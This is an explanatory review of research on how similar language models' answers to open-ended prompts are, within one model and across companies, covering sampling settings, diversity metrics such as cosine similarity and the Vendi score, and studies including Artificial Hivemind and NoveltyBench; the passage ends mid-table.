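# Homogeneity of open-ended outputs within and across language models

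## Open-ended prompts and how the similarity of answers is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give much the same answer to a request that has many good answers. This happens both when one model answers the same request repeatedly and when models from several companies answer it. Researchers study the effect because many people now get drafts and ideas from a few models, so a habit the models share could narrow what people write and think. The effect also matters for research, because AI agents now propose experiments as well as run them.

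An open-ended prompt has many acceptable answers and no single correct one. The usual example is "Write a metaphor about time", which could be answered by comparing time to a river, a thief, a weaver or a candle. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected fifty answers to this prompt from each of 25 models. They also sorted short English queries that people had typed into a chatbot into 26,070 open-ended and 8,817 closed ones. About 15% of the open-ended queries asked for brainstorming or ideas.

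### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a random draw picks the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose the model has written "Time is a" and, to keep things small, only three words can follow: "river", "thief" and "weaver". The model gives them raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. A formula with one adjustable setting, the temperature *t*, turns the scores *u* into probabilities:

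$$p_i=\frac{e^{u_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/t}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the three words have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The gap widens to 87%, 12% and 2% at 0.5, and shrinks to 51%, 31% and 19% at 2. Once the model has drawn "river", the rest of the answer builds on that word. Ten answers can therefore share an idea set by one early word and still differ in almost every sentence.

The other common setting is top-p, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced as nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. With *p* = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "river" and "thief" together reach 91%, so "weaver" drops out and the share of "river" rises from 67% to 73%.

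Sampling methods cut the tail because both extremes produce poor text. Working with GPT-2, a 2019 model, Holtzman and colleagues found that always searching for the most probable text produced bland passages that fell into loops. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens add up to a sizeable chance of picking a bad one. Temperature has the same trade-off, which limits how much variety raising it can add.

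For their main measurements, Jiang and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens, and a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Apart from the excluded tokens, the answers therefore reflect what the model learned. Later studies cannot always copy these settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature and top-p. According to a user's table in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't allow sampling settings either. For such models, the developer fixes the sampling settings that affect how much the answers vary.

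Intra-model repetition is similarity among the answers one model gives when sampled repeatedly on the same prompt. Inter-model homogeneity is similarity among the answers different models give to the same prompt. A base model has only learned to predict text. It becomes a post-trained model when its developer tunes it on instructions, preferences or rewards, which tends to make its output less varied.

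Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its probability on a few answers even though many are acceptable. Researchers earlier used the term for a fault of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, found that the output of these networks could be less varied than their training data even when it included every category in that data. Similarly, a language model may be able to produce many metaphors for time but almost always compare it to a river.

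### When sameness is a fault

Whether low variety is a defect depends on the purpose of the task. A user who asks who runs Microsoft wants the same name every time, but a user who asks for ten product names wants ten different ones. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, builds a framework on this point, in which variation counts as creativity in brainstorming and as hallucination in answers to factual questions.

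Many requests call for both consistency and variety. In Dhingra's example, someone asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The answer should stick to verified facts about drug interactions and consistently avoid dangerous doses, while covering a range of treatments. Code is similar in that two programs may look quite different as long as they do the same thing.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide tasks more finely, into eight types, and state what would count as a real difference between answers for each. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" allows no real difference. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" allows different correct answers, and a request to roll an imaginary die should give different numbers. Answers to "How many divisors does 196 have?" may differ only in method. A request to design a comfortable,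 low-energy room invites different solutions, and a request to explain why Isaac Newton is famous allows different factual perspectives. Riddles should differ in their creative elements, and advice on a Mother's Day gift should differ in the view it takes.

Some tasks therefore have both open and closed parts, and a single similarity score does not show in which part the answers differ. Most experiments on homogeneity avoid this problem by using only prompts where variety is welcome. Their results do not carry over to factual questions, where high similarity might be desirable.

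### From pairs of answers to one number

To compare thousands of answers, researchers usually begin with an embedding model, a separate program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors *x* and *y* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

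The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

The main statistic in *Artificial Hivemind* is average pairwise similarity, which is the average cosine similarity over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs. The paper measures intra-model repetition with pairs from one model and inter-model homogeneity with pairs from two different models.

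A duplicate threshold turns the same cosines into a yes-or-no judgement. The researcher picks a value, often 0.8, and treats every pair above it as near-copies, though the right value is disputed. Two texts can also duplicate a third without duplicating each other. If text B lies 30 degrees from A and 30 degrees from C, on opposite sides, then B duplicates both of them (cosine 0.87), but A and C do not duplicate each other (cosine 0.5). The researcher then has to decide whether to count the three texts as one idea or two.

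Another approach ignores distances and counts ideas. A reader, human or machine, labels each answer with the idea it expresses, and the question becomes how evenly the answers spread over the labels. Shannon entropy measures this. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers with idea *i*, then

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i ,\qquad \text{effective number}=e^{H}$$

The effective number of ideas in a pool of answers is how many equally common ideas would be as varied as the pool. If eight of ten answers compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The river contributes 0.179 to the entropy and the other two contribute 0.230 each, for a total of 0.639. The effective number is *e* raised to that total, or about 1.9, so the pool of three ideas is slightly less varied than an even split between two.

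Real data can look much like this. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) labelled 617 answers from 15 models, where each answer offered exactly one metaphor for time. The river appeared in 85.1% of the answers and the next most common idea in 5.2%, and the effective number of ideas was 1.86. They recommend reading that figure alongside the share of the most common idea, since a value near two could also come from two about equally common ideas.

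The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng, carries the effective number over to embeddings and needs no labels. It starts with a table *K* of the similarity between every pair among *n* texts, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing the table by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ, which measure how much of the pool lies along each independent direction, are never negative and add up to 1. They can therefore stand in for the shares:

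$$\text{Vendi score}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and *n* if no two have anything in common. In the ten-answer example, if two answers have similarity 1 when they share an idea and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is again 1.9. Ecologists developed effective numbers to describe how many species a habitat holds. They use a family of them called Hill numbers, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the rest of that family.

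The exponential gives the Vendi score a sensible scale. If a large pool divides equally among *m* unrelated ideas, its average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/*m*. That is 0.5 for two ideas, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so each doubling raises the average by less than the one before. The Vendi scores for the same pools are 2, 4 and 8. The average's shrinking increases are one of Friedman and Dieng's main objections to using averages. They also warn that their score does not measure quality, so random nonsense would score very well.

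### Within each model, between models, and in the pool

When the answers of fifteen models are pooled, any of these measures gives a single figure that combines the variety within each model's answers with the differences between models. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from ecology. Two forests have the same fifty species. In the first, every small plot contains all fifty, while in the second, each plot contains a single species that varies from plot to plot. Counting the species across the whole forest gives fifty in both cases.

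Plots correspond to models here. Diversity within each model is the average variety of one model's own answers, and it is low when intra-model repetition is high. Diversity between models is the variety among the models' average answers, and it is low when inter-model homogeneity is high. Pooled diversity takes all the answers together. (Ecologists write these as alpha, beta and gamma.)

For one measure the parts add up exactly. Rao's quadratic entropy, *Q*, is the average of one minus the cosine over all pairs, with each text also paired with itself. If every model contributes the same number of answers, and *Q* between models is the variance of their average vectors, then

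$$Q_{\text{pooled}}=Q_{\text{within}}+Q_{\text{between}}$$

Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models for metaphors on twelve topics and found variation of about 0.191 within models and 0.341 across the pooled answers. The difference of 0.150, roughly 44% of the total, is variation between models. Some of it may reflect companies' different habits of length and tone rather than different ideas, since those habits also shift a model's average vector.

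Measuring similarity within and across models separately shows whether a user can get more variety by asking several models. This works if each model repeats itself but the models differ from one another. It helps little if each model's answers vary but all the models produce the same range of answers. "Artificial Hivemind" claims that diversity is low both within and across models, which a pooled score alone could not establish.

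### What the measures miss

An embedding reflects a text's topic, wording, length and tone as well as its idea. Two different metaphors in the same polished register can therefore have similar embeddings, while the embeddings of one metaphor in two very different wordings can be far apart. Two made-up pools of ten answers illustrate this. The first is the earlier example with word-for-word repeats: eight copies of a river metaphor, one thief metaphor and one weaver metaphor. Any two of these three distinct texts have a cosine similarity of 0.7. The second pool contains a single river metaphor in ten wordings, any two of which have a cosine similarity of 0.75.

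| Measure | Three metaphors, split 8, 1 and 1 | One metaphor in ten wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of ideas | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Average pairwise cosine | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Pairs above a threshold of 0.8 | 62% | 0% |
| Vendi score | 1.4 | 2.8 |

All three embedding measures rate the second pool as more varied, although it contains only one idea. The Vendi score does no better than the simple average here because it is computed from the same cosines. The numbers are invented, and word-for-word copies exaggerate the effect, but in real answers the cosines of pairs that share an idea do overlap with those of pairs that don't. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the ideas in answers to 15 prompts, then checked how well cosine alone could identify pairs that shared an idea. A pair that shared an idea had a higher cosine than a pair that did not about 73% of the time, compared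 with 50% for guessing.

How well measures of similarity agree with human readers varies with the task. Jain and colleagues showed people 105 pairs of answers and asked whether a user would find them meaningfully different. The embedding measure had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the majority verdict (1 would be perfect), and a simple measure of vocabulary had 0.63. Three language models told what counts as a difference for each type of task reached 0.90 to 0.94. Most of their advantage came from tasks with clear criteria. On creative writing, where the readers agreed with one another least, the embedding measure scored 0.79 and the language models between 0.67 and 0.87. The study is small, with 15 pairs per type of task, and all the answers came from one model, GPT-4o.

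The diversity of a whole pool of answers is easier to judge than the similarity of a pair. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had five experts make pairwise comparisons of the diversity of AI-written research proposals. The Vendi score matched the experts' judgments in 87% of cases, and average pairwise distance matched them in 81%. These results give decent support for using either measure to rank sets of proposals, but weaker support for treating a particular value as proof that two proposals are the same.

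*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the measures themselves, comparing 21 of them. It breaks diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fill them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). For each component, Su and colleagues built sequences of five collections of 10,000 items each, in which only that component changed, and checked whether each measure put the five in the right order. No measure responded to one component alone. Average pairwise distance did well on simulated vectors, but on sentences from Wikipedia its correlation with the right order fell to about half, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. They rate Graph Entropy as the best all-round measure, followed by a version of the Vendi score.

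That advice should be applied to chatbot answers with some care, because the test used single encyclopedia sentences and answers to open-ended prompts often run to paragraphs. The results also depended on the embedding model, so a similarity score means little unless the model that produced it is named. With one alternative model, average pairwise distance performed reasonably well on both variety and balance. With embeddings that capture writing style, no measure could track differences in meaning, as one would expect.

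One weakness of counting ideas is that the result depends on how finely the ideas are divided. A reader who groups "ocean" and "tide" with "river" will get a lower effective number than one who counts them separately. Answers that list several options cause more trouble. Dhingra distinguishes variety across repeated answers from variety within one answer, and the count depends heavily on how the researcher treats the second kind. Of the 750 time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues gathered, 132 were lists of several comparisons. The effective number was 6.23 when every comparison in those lists was counted, and 1.86, the figure given above, when the lists were excluded.

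Two reasonable embedding measures can place the same data at opposite ends of a ranking. Among the twelve topics in that study, time was the least varied by average similarity within each model, but the second most varied by effective rank, which applies the Vendi formula to the spread of the vectors around their average. The average similarity is high because the answers sit close to one dominant metaphor, and the effective rank is high because the little scatter that remains points in many directions.

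## Repetition within one model and agreement between models

Earlier tests of variety mostly used artificial tasks, such as asking a model for a random number or a name. Jiang and colleagues examined whether models' answers are also repetitive on requests people actually make. They took their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and called the dataset Infinity-Chat.

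### From real chats to 100 test prompts

The prompts came from 37,426 messages that users had sent to GPT-4. All were in English, between 15 and 200 characters long, free of toxic content and from conversations with a single exchange. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, classified each message by whether it sought meaningful information, whether it was just a greeting or a question about the chatbot, and whether it allowed one good answer or many. Unclear messages were reworded. This produced the 26,070 open-ended and 8,817 closed prompts mentioned earlier. The remaining 2,500 or so messages were in neither group.

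To find out what kinds of open-ended prompts people write, the researchers labelled about 100 by hand and regrouped the labels into 6 broad categories and 17 subcategories. GPT-4o then used these categories to label the whole set, and suggested 314 more that the scheme lacked. Creative content had the largest share, at 58.0% of prompts. Requests for less common kinds of writing made up 38.5%, and explanations of concepts, help with skills, analytical questions and hypothetical scenarios made up 22% to 24% each. The shares add up to more than 100% because a prompt could have several labels.

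The similarity tests used 100 of these prompts, which people had confirmed were open-ended. Since the wider dataset leans heavily towards creative writing, the results probably apply more to blurbs, mottos and stories than to brainstorming.

### Fifty answers from one model

Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, choosing the strongest or largest from each major family. Each of the 25 answered 100 prompts fifty times each, giving 125,000 answers. For each model and prompt, the researchers embedded the fifty answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs.

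The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the combinations and 0.9 in about 44%. One model's average was above 0.9 on 61% of the prompts, and another's on only 23%. Min-p sampling, a method designed to add variety, left most of the repetition in place.

Answers to different prompts, paired at random, have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Comparing against that baseline exaggerates the effect, however. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even different ideas have a similarity of about 0.7 when they answer the same prompt. An average of 0.8 is therefore high, but it doesn't mean that a model's fifty answers were all the same.

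### Agreement between companies' models

Jiang and colleagues then compared answers from different models to the same prompt. The average similarity for a pair of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's qwen-max scored 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. OpenAI's GPT models and the Qwen models that Alibaba sells as a service tended to give answers similar even to those of models outside their own families. The researchers suggest that shared training data, or training on text written by other models, could explain the similarity, but the companies don't publish enough about their training to check.

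Some of the overlap is word for word. When a prompt asked for a two- or three-sentence description of a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". When another asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, qwen-max and qwen-plus both gave "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Although the mottos match exactly, they are weaker evidence than the iPhone phrases, which came from two different companies' models. Both Qwen models come from Alibaba and may well share training data and methods.

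The researchers also tested whether the most similar answers come from different models. For each prompt, they pooled all 1,250 answers, picked out the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. The count averaged about 8 and was more than 10 for some prompts. It would be 1 if every model had its own distinct way of answering and, by Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation, about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. The models therefore clearly overlap, but they are some way from interchangeable.

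Very short answers show this mixture more clearly. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used 96 questions that ask for a single word, such as "Name a smell" or "Name a poet". The questions come from Parikh's earlier survey of 105 models, *The One-Word Census* (2026), which put each question to each model eight times at a temperature of 1. Models agree strongly on questions like these, but Parikh could still usually tell which of 94 models had produced a set of answers.

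A model's profile records how often it gave each word in reply to each question. To identify an unknown model, Parikh collects new answers and adds up the logarithms of their probabilities under each profile, with a small allowance for words the profiled model has not used before. He then chooses the profile with the highest total. With one answer per question, this identifies the right model 55% of the time from 10 questions, 78% from 20 and 92.5% from 40. Guessing would succeed 1.1% of the time.

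A model can be identified from its answers because models that depart from the consensus tend to do so in the same way each time. If most models answer "lavender" and one answers "petrichor", that model will probably answer "petrichor" again. Much of the identifying information is in the answers a model gives less often. In a comparison on 66 of the questions, matching new answers against only each model's most frequent word identified the model 76% of the time, compared with 92% for the full method.

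Two chatbots will often give the same answer to a question, but they may still have quite different tendencies that only show up over dozens of questions. The term "hivemind" describes the common answers fairly well but overstates how similar the models are overall.

### Ratings of equally good answers

The Infinity-Chat paper also examines whether automatic scoring gives similar scores to different answers that people like equally. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores each answer to predict how much people will like it. They also use language models to judge answers. If people like two mottos equally but a reward model consistently scores one higher, training on those scores will favour that motto.

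Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings. They took 15 answers to each of 50 prompts and had 25 people score each answer from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. The other 12,500 came from showing people 10 pairs of answers per prompt and having 25 people choose the better answer in each pair. The raters often disagreed. Earlier preference datasets typically had only a few raters per item, too few to tell whether people disagree about an answer or simply find it mediocre.

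The researchers compared these ratings with scores from 6 reward models, 4 AI judges and 56 language models. The language models' scores were based on the probability each model assigned to an answer. All three kinds of score tracked the average human rating less well among answers of similar quality and among answers that divided the raters. The same pattern appeared in the paired comparisons.

Part of that drop is expected. Even if the scoring is as good as before, a correlation tends to fall when only answers of similar quality remain, because their ratings are less spread out. Answers that divide people also tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, which narrows the spread too. Some of the samples were also small. The most disputed 2% of the 750 rated answers is 15 answers, and the largest group of disputed answers, the top 16%, is 120. The paired comparisons are more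 reliable because even the narrowest selection kept 300 of the 500 pairs.

The ratings therefore suggest that current scoring methods are least reliable when several answers are about equally good. They do not show that this unreliability causes models to repeat themselves. Showing this would require an experiment that changed only the scoring.

### What other researchers have reproduced

Schaeffer and colleagues, who criticize the original paper, reproduced its main result for single models. They tested metaphors on twelve topics with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, using the same embedding model and almost the same sampling settings. The average similarity within a model was 0.805. A second embedding model, from Google, gave consistent results.

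This was not an exact repeat, because the prompts did not come from Infinity-Chat. The two headline numbers also aren't directly comparable, because the original paper's 79% is the share of combinations with an average above 0.8, while 0.805 is itself an average, and roughly half of the combinations behind it could fall below 0.8. Taking the midpoint of each similarity band in the original paper's chart gives an overall average of about 0.86, which can be compared with 0.805. The newer models may be slightly less repetitive, or metaphors may vary more than responses to the original prompts. The data can't separate the two explanations, but both sets of models repeat themselves a lot.

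*Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused 15 of the original open-ended questions to get a baseline for a system meant to make answers more varied. Four models, versions of Claude, Gemini, Qwen and GPT, each answered every question fifty times. Similarity between answers from the same model was concentrated between 0.8 and 1.0. Similarity between models was often above 0.75, and reached 0.78 for a small Qwen model and a GPT model. Because the study used only 15 questions, it adds just a little support for the result on agreement between models. Neither repeat covered the reward models and judges.

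### Counting distinct answers

All of these results rely on embeddings, which also pick up topic, tone and length. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) instead counts how many meaningfully different answers a model gives in ten tries. It came out six months before the Infinity-Chat paper and has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, including "Tell me a riddle" and "What's the best car to get in 2023?", and took the other 1,000 from WildChat, so the prompts are not entirely independent of Infinity-Chat, though the method is.

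Zhang and colleagues count two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them. On the remaining 100, its labels matched the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, or 71% according to the appendix. To score another model, they use the trained model to compare each of that model's ten answers, in order, with one example from every group found so far. Each answer joins the first group it matches, or starts a new group if it matches none. The final number of groups is the number of distinct answers.

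A second score, called utility, takes quality into account. It imagines a user who asks for another answer with probability *p* each time, and who gains nothing from an answer that repeats an earlier one:

$$U=\frac{n_1u_1+p\,n_2u_2+p^2\,n_3u_3+\dots+p^{k-1}\,n_ku_k}{1+p+p^2+\dots+p^{k-1}}$$

Here *k* is the number of answers, *u*ᵢ is the quality of answer *i* on a scale from 1 to 10, and *n*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it isn't. Zhang and colleagues set *p* to 0.8 and *k* to 10. A model that gave one perfect answer and then repeated it nine times would score 2.24 out of 10.

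The NoveltyBench leaderboard lists 20 models, and these eight cover its range:

| Model | Distinct answers in 10 tries | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 3.25 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.49 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 3.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.74 | 2.81 |

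In the original paper's table, every model has almost exactly one fewer distinct answer, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.76 and GPT-4o has 2.88. The utility scores and the order of the models are the same in both. By either count, the best-known commercial models gave fewer than four distinct answers in ten tries. In the paper's examples, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers to the question about cars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility of 2.36 is barely above the score for a single perfect answer.

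Smaller models tended to give more varied answers. Google's Gemma 2 went from 6.66 distinct answers at 2 billion parameters to 4.25 at 9 billion and 4.03 at 27 billion. The pattern is less regular for Meta's Llama 3, where the largest model gave more distinct answers than the 70-billion-parameter one. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of any model on the list, but its low utility suggests that many of them weren't very good.

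Every score on the NoveltyBench leaderboard dates from March 2025, several model generations ago. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) gathers results from several creativity benchmarks but has no NoveltyBench score for Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most recent scores come from Tu and colleagues, who reported 3.09 for a small Qwen3 model and 2.65 for GPT-4o-mini. They appear to use the NoveltyBench paper's lower count, since their GPT-4o-mini score matches the paper's. If so, the two scores would be 4.09 and 3.65 on the leaderboard's count. Neither model was near the frontier in 2026. The benchmark gives good independent evidence that models repeated themselves in early 2025, but it can't show whether they have improved since.

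### Are models becoming more alike?

To measure change over time, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the same tests to 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. Every model answered the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts and completed the Alternate Uses Task for ten objects. In this psychological test, participants list unusual uses for a common object such as a shoe or a hammer.

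The models' release dates fell in 27 different months. Patel and colleagues grouped these into nine periods of three months each, skipping months in which none of the models came out. Within each period, they compared models from different companies. For two models *i* and *j*, they took one minus the cosine similarity of the answers to each prompt and averaged over the *P* prompts:

$$\bar d_{ij}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\bigl(1-\cos(x_{i,p},x_{j,p})\bigr)$$

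A smaller distance means more similar answers. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the distances, with *b* standing for the number of the period from 1 to 9:

$$\bar d_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\, b_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

The slope β is the average change in distance from one period to the next. Some companies released many more models than others and would have dominated the result, so Patel and colleagues randomly drew one model per company in each period and fitted the line. They repeated this 1,000 times and report the median slope.

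| Prompts | Slope per period | Average distance in the first period | Change along the fitted line, first to ninth period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | −0.01385 | about 0.50 | −0.111 |
| Infinity-Chat | −0.00167 | about 0.34 | −0.013 |

All 1,000 slopes were negative for both sets of prompts, so the direction of the trend does not depend on which model represents each company. Distances shrank about eight times as fast on the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test, as on Infinity-Chat, which consists of requests from real users. Over the whole period, they fell by roughly 22% from their starting level on the Alternate Uses Task and only 4% on Infinity-Chat. Models' answers to the Alternate Uses Task were less alike than their answers to Infinity-Chat at the start, and remained so after the decline.

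The evidence for the larger decline is also weaker. It comes from only ten objects, and the researchers turned each model's whole list of uses into a single embedding. The embeddings could therefore have become more similar because the models used a similar layout or level of detail, even if they didn't suggest more of the same uses. Patel and colleagues leave the effect of answer length to future work. Their 1,000 repetitions test whether the result depends on the choice of models, but not whether it depends on the choice of objects or embedding model.

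Some answers may also have come from the wrong model, though the risk is small. Patel and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter rather than directly. In October 2026, Parikh checked 96 of OpenRouter's connections to open models, and 92 gave answers that matched the advertised model. One of the exceptions was running Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A mix-up like that would make two companies' models appear to agree almost perfectly. Such cases seem too rare to produce the trend, but the change on Infinity-Chat is small, so modest errors matter more there.

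Patel and colleagues' data support the claim that models from different companies give more similar answers than they used to, but not the broader conclusion that models are becoming less creative. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the study can't show whether individual models repeat themselves more. Its similarity levels also can't be compared with the 0.71 to 0.82 from the original paper, because it used a different embedding model.

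### More facts from each model, but fewer than a web search

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found a trend that seems to go the other way. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, they measured how many different factual claims a model makes about a topic. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, on 155 topics such as nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop.

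Every model answered 200 differently worded requests on each topic, such as "write me an essay about" the topic. The researchers took the wordings from a larger collection based on real users' requests, after removing creative writing. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million separate claims. Another program put two claims in the same group if each implied the other. The score for a topic is the effective number of groups.

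Wright and colleagues also had to make the samples comparable. A repetitive model soon runs out of new claims, while a varied one keeps producing rare ones that a short sample would miss. Samples of equal size would make the varied model look less varied than it is. The researchers estimated how much of each model's full range its sample covered, then cut down the larger samples until coverage was equal. The grouping missed about 14% of the claims that belonged in an existing group. This probably inflates the scores somewhat, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

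Newer models generally made a wider range of claims than older ones. Qwen was the only family without this trend, and the largest increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 had the highest average score, at 2,621. Wright and colleagues ran the same analysis on up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic, and those pages scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher. The university's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but GPT-5's score is about 16% below the search score. The true gap may be larger, because the search sample often covered less of its full range than the models' samples did.

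Letting models draw on web pages while answering added about 660 to an average score of 940. Larger models scored lower, as they often did on NoveltyBench. Small models scored about 220 higher than medium-sized ones, and large models about 190 lower. Something other than size must therefore have made newer models more varied.

The two trends are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Wright and colleagues measured the range of claims that one model makes across many requests, while Patel and colleagues measured how similar two companies' models are when they answer the same request. Both can increase at once. Suppose two older models each make 1,000 different claims about a topic and have 400 of them in common, while their successors each make 2,000 and have 1,600 in common. Each model's range has doubled, but the share of its claims that the other model also makes has risen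 from 40% to 80%. The total number of different claims from the two models together has also grown, from 1,600 to 2,400.

The kinds of request differ too. Wright and colleagues left out creative writing, which makes up more than half of Infinity-Chat and is where it is easiest to notice that different models often give the same answer. A newer model may include more facts about the Berlin Wall in a long answer without suggesting more inventive uses for a shoe.

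The studies also cover different years. The newest models in the Copenhagen study came out in 2025, while Patel and colleagues included models up to July 2026 and found that the decline on Infinity-Chat was clearest from 2025 onwards. The range of claims may have stopped growing since then, or it may have kept growing while the models' answers moved closer together. Testing the 2026 models with the Copenhagen method would show which happened. Repetition within a single model still needs a test that gives old and new models the same prompts and samples each of them many times.

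## How much similarity the prompt alone produces

Two answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ, because they cover the same subject, run to a similar length and share a chatbot's polite tone. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these shared features account for much of the similarity reported in "Artificial Hivemind", and that the paper's baseline was too weak to show how much. Jiang and colleagues, who wrote the paper, had privately shared answers from 43 of the models they studied, so both groups worked from largely the same data.

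### What a request settles in advance

Many Infinity-Chat prompts leave less room for variation than "open-ended" suggests. One asks for a 30-word essay on global warming, another for a sentence that ends in "apple", and another for a blurb introducing a religion called The Next Exodus Society. Any competent reply to the last one will name the religion, describe it in a few lines and sound inviting. Jiang and colleagues had three people check each of 100 prompts, and for 89 of them a majority judged the prompt open-ended. About 19% of the ratings put the number of reasonable answers below three, and 35% put it above twenty.

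Two smaller experiments in the original paper help show how much the request determines the answer. In one, GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts, and 42 models answered every version 20 times. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings of the same request, so the exact wording accounts for only about 0.04 of the similarity.

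In the other experiment, the researchers split prompts by how many reasonable answers people thought they allowed. Prompts that at least one rater thought allowed more than twenty had an average similarity of 0.800, compared with 0.837 for the rest. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models don't necessarily give more varied answers when a prompt allows them. But a prompt that allows more answers still fixes the topic and usually the format, and the embedding similarity may mostly reflect those.

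### A baseline made of different ideas

To call answers too similar, a researcher needs to know how similar they would be without the effect. Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired answers to different prompts as their baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this with the shared data and found a median similarity of about 0.11. A similarity of 0.8 is higher than 99.95% of the random pairs. But any writer who keeps to the subject, human or machine, will give answers to the same prompt that are more alike than a random pair, which might consist of the blurb for The Next Exodus Society and a 100-word account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen.

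Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. Deciding which pairs have different ideas is hard, so they tried two methods, using the 50 prompts for which the original paper had collected human ratings.

The first method used a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN to find dense groups among the embeddings of each prompt's answers. The researchers then compared only answers from different groups. On 34 of the 50 prompts, HDBSCAN found fewer than three groups or more than ten, or left out over half the answers as noise. For those prompts, the researchers switched to a method that always makes five groups.

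In the second method, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that wrote none of the answers, read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and labeled each answer with one core idea. The researchers then compared answers with different labels.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different groups (50 prompts) | 0.723 | 32% |
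| Same prompt, different labelled ideas (15 prompts) | 0.703 | 20% |

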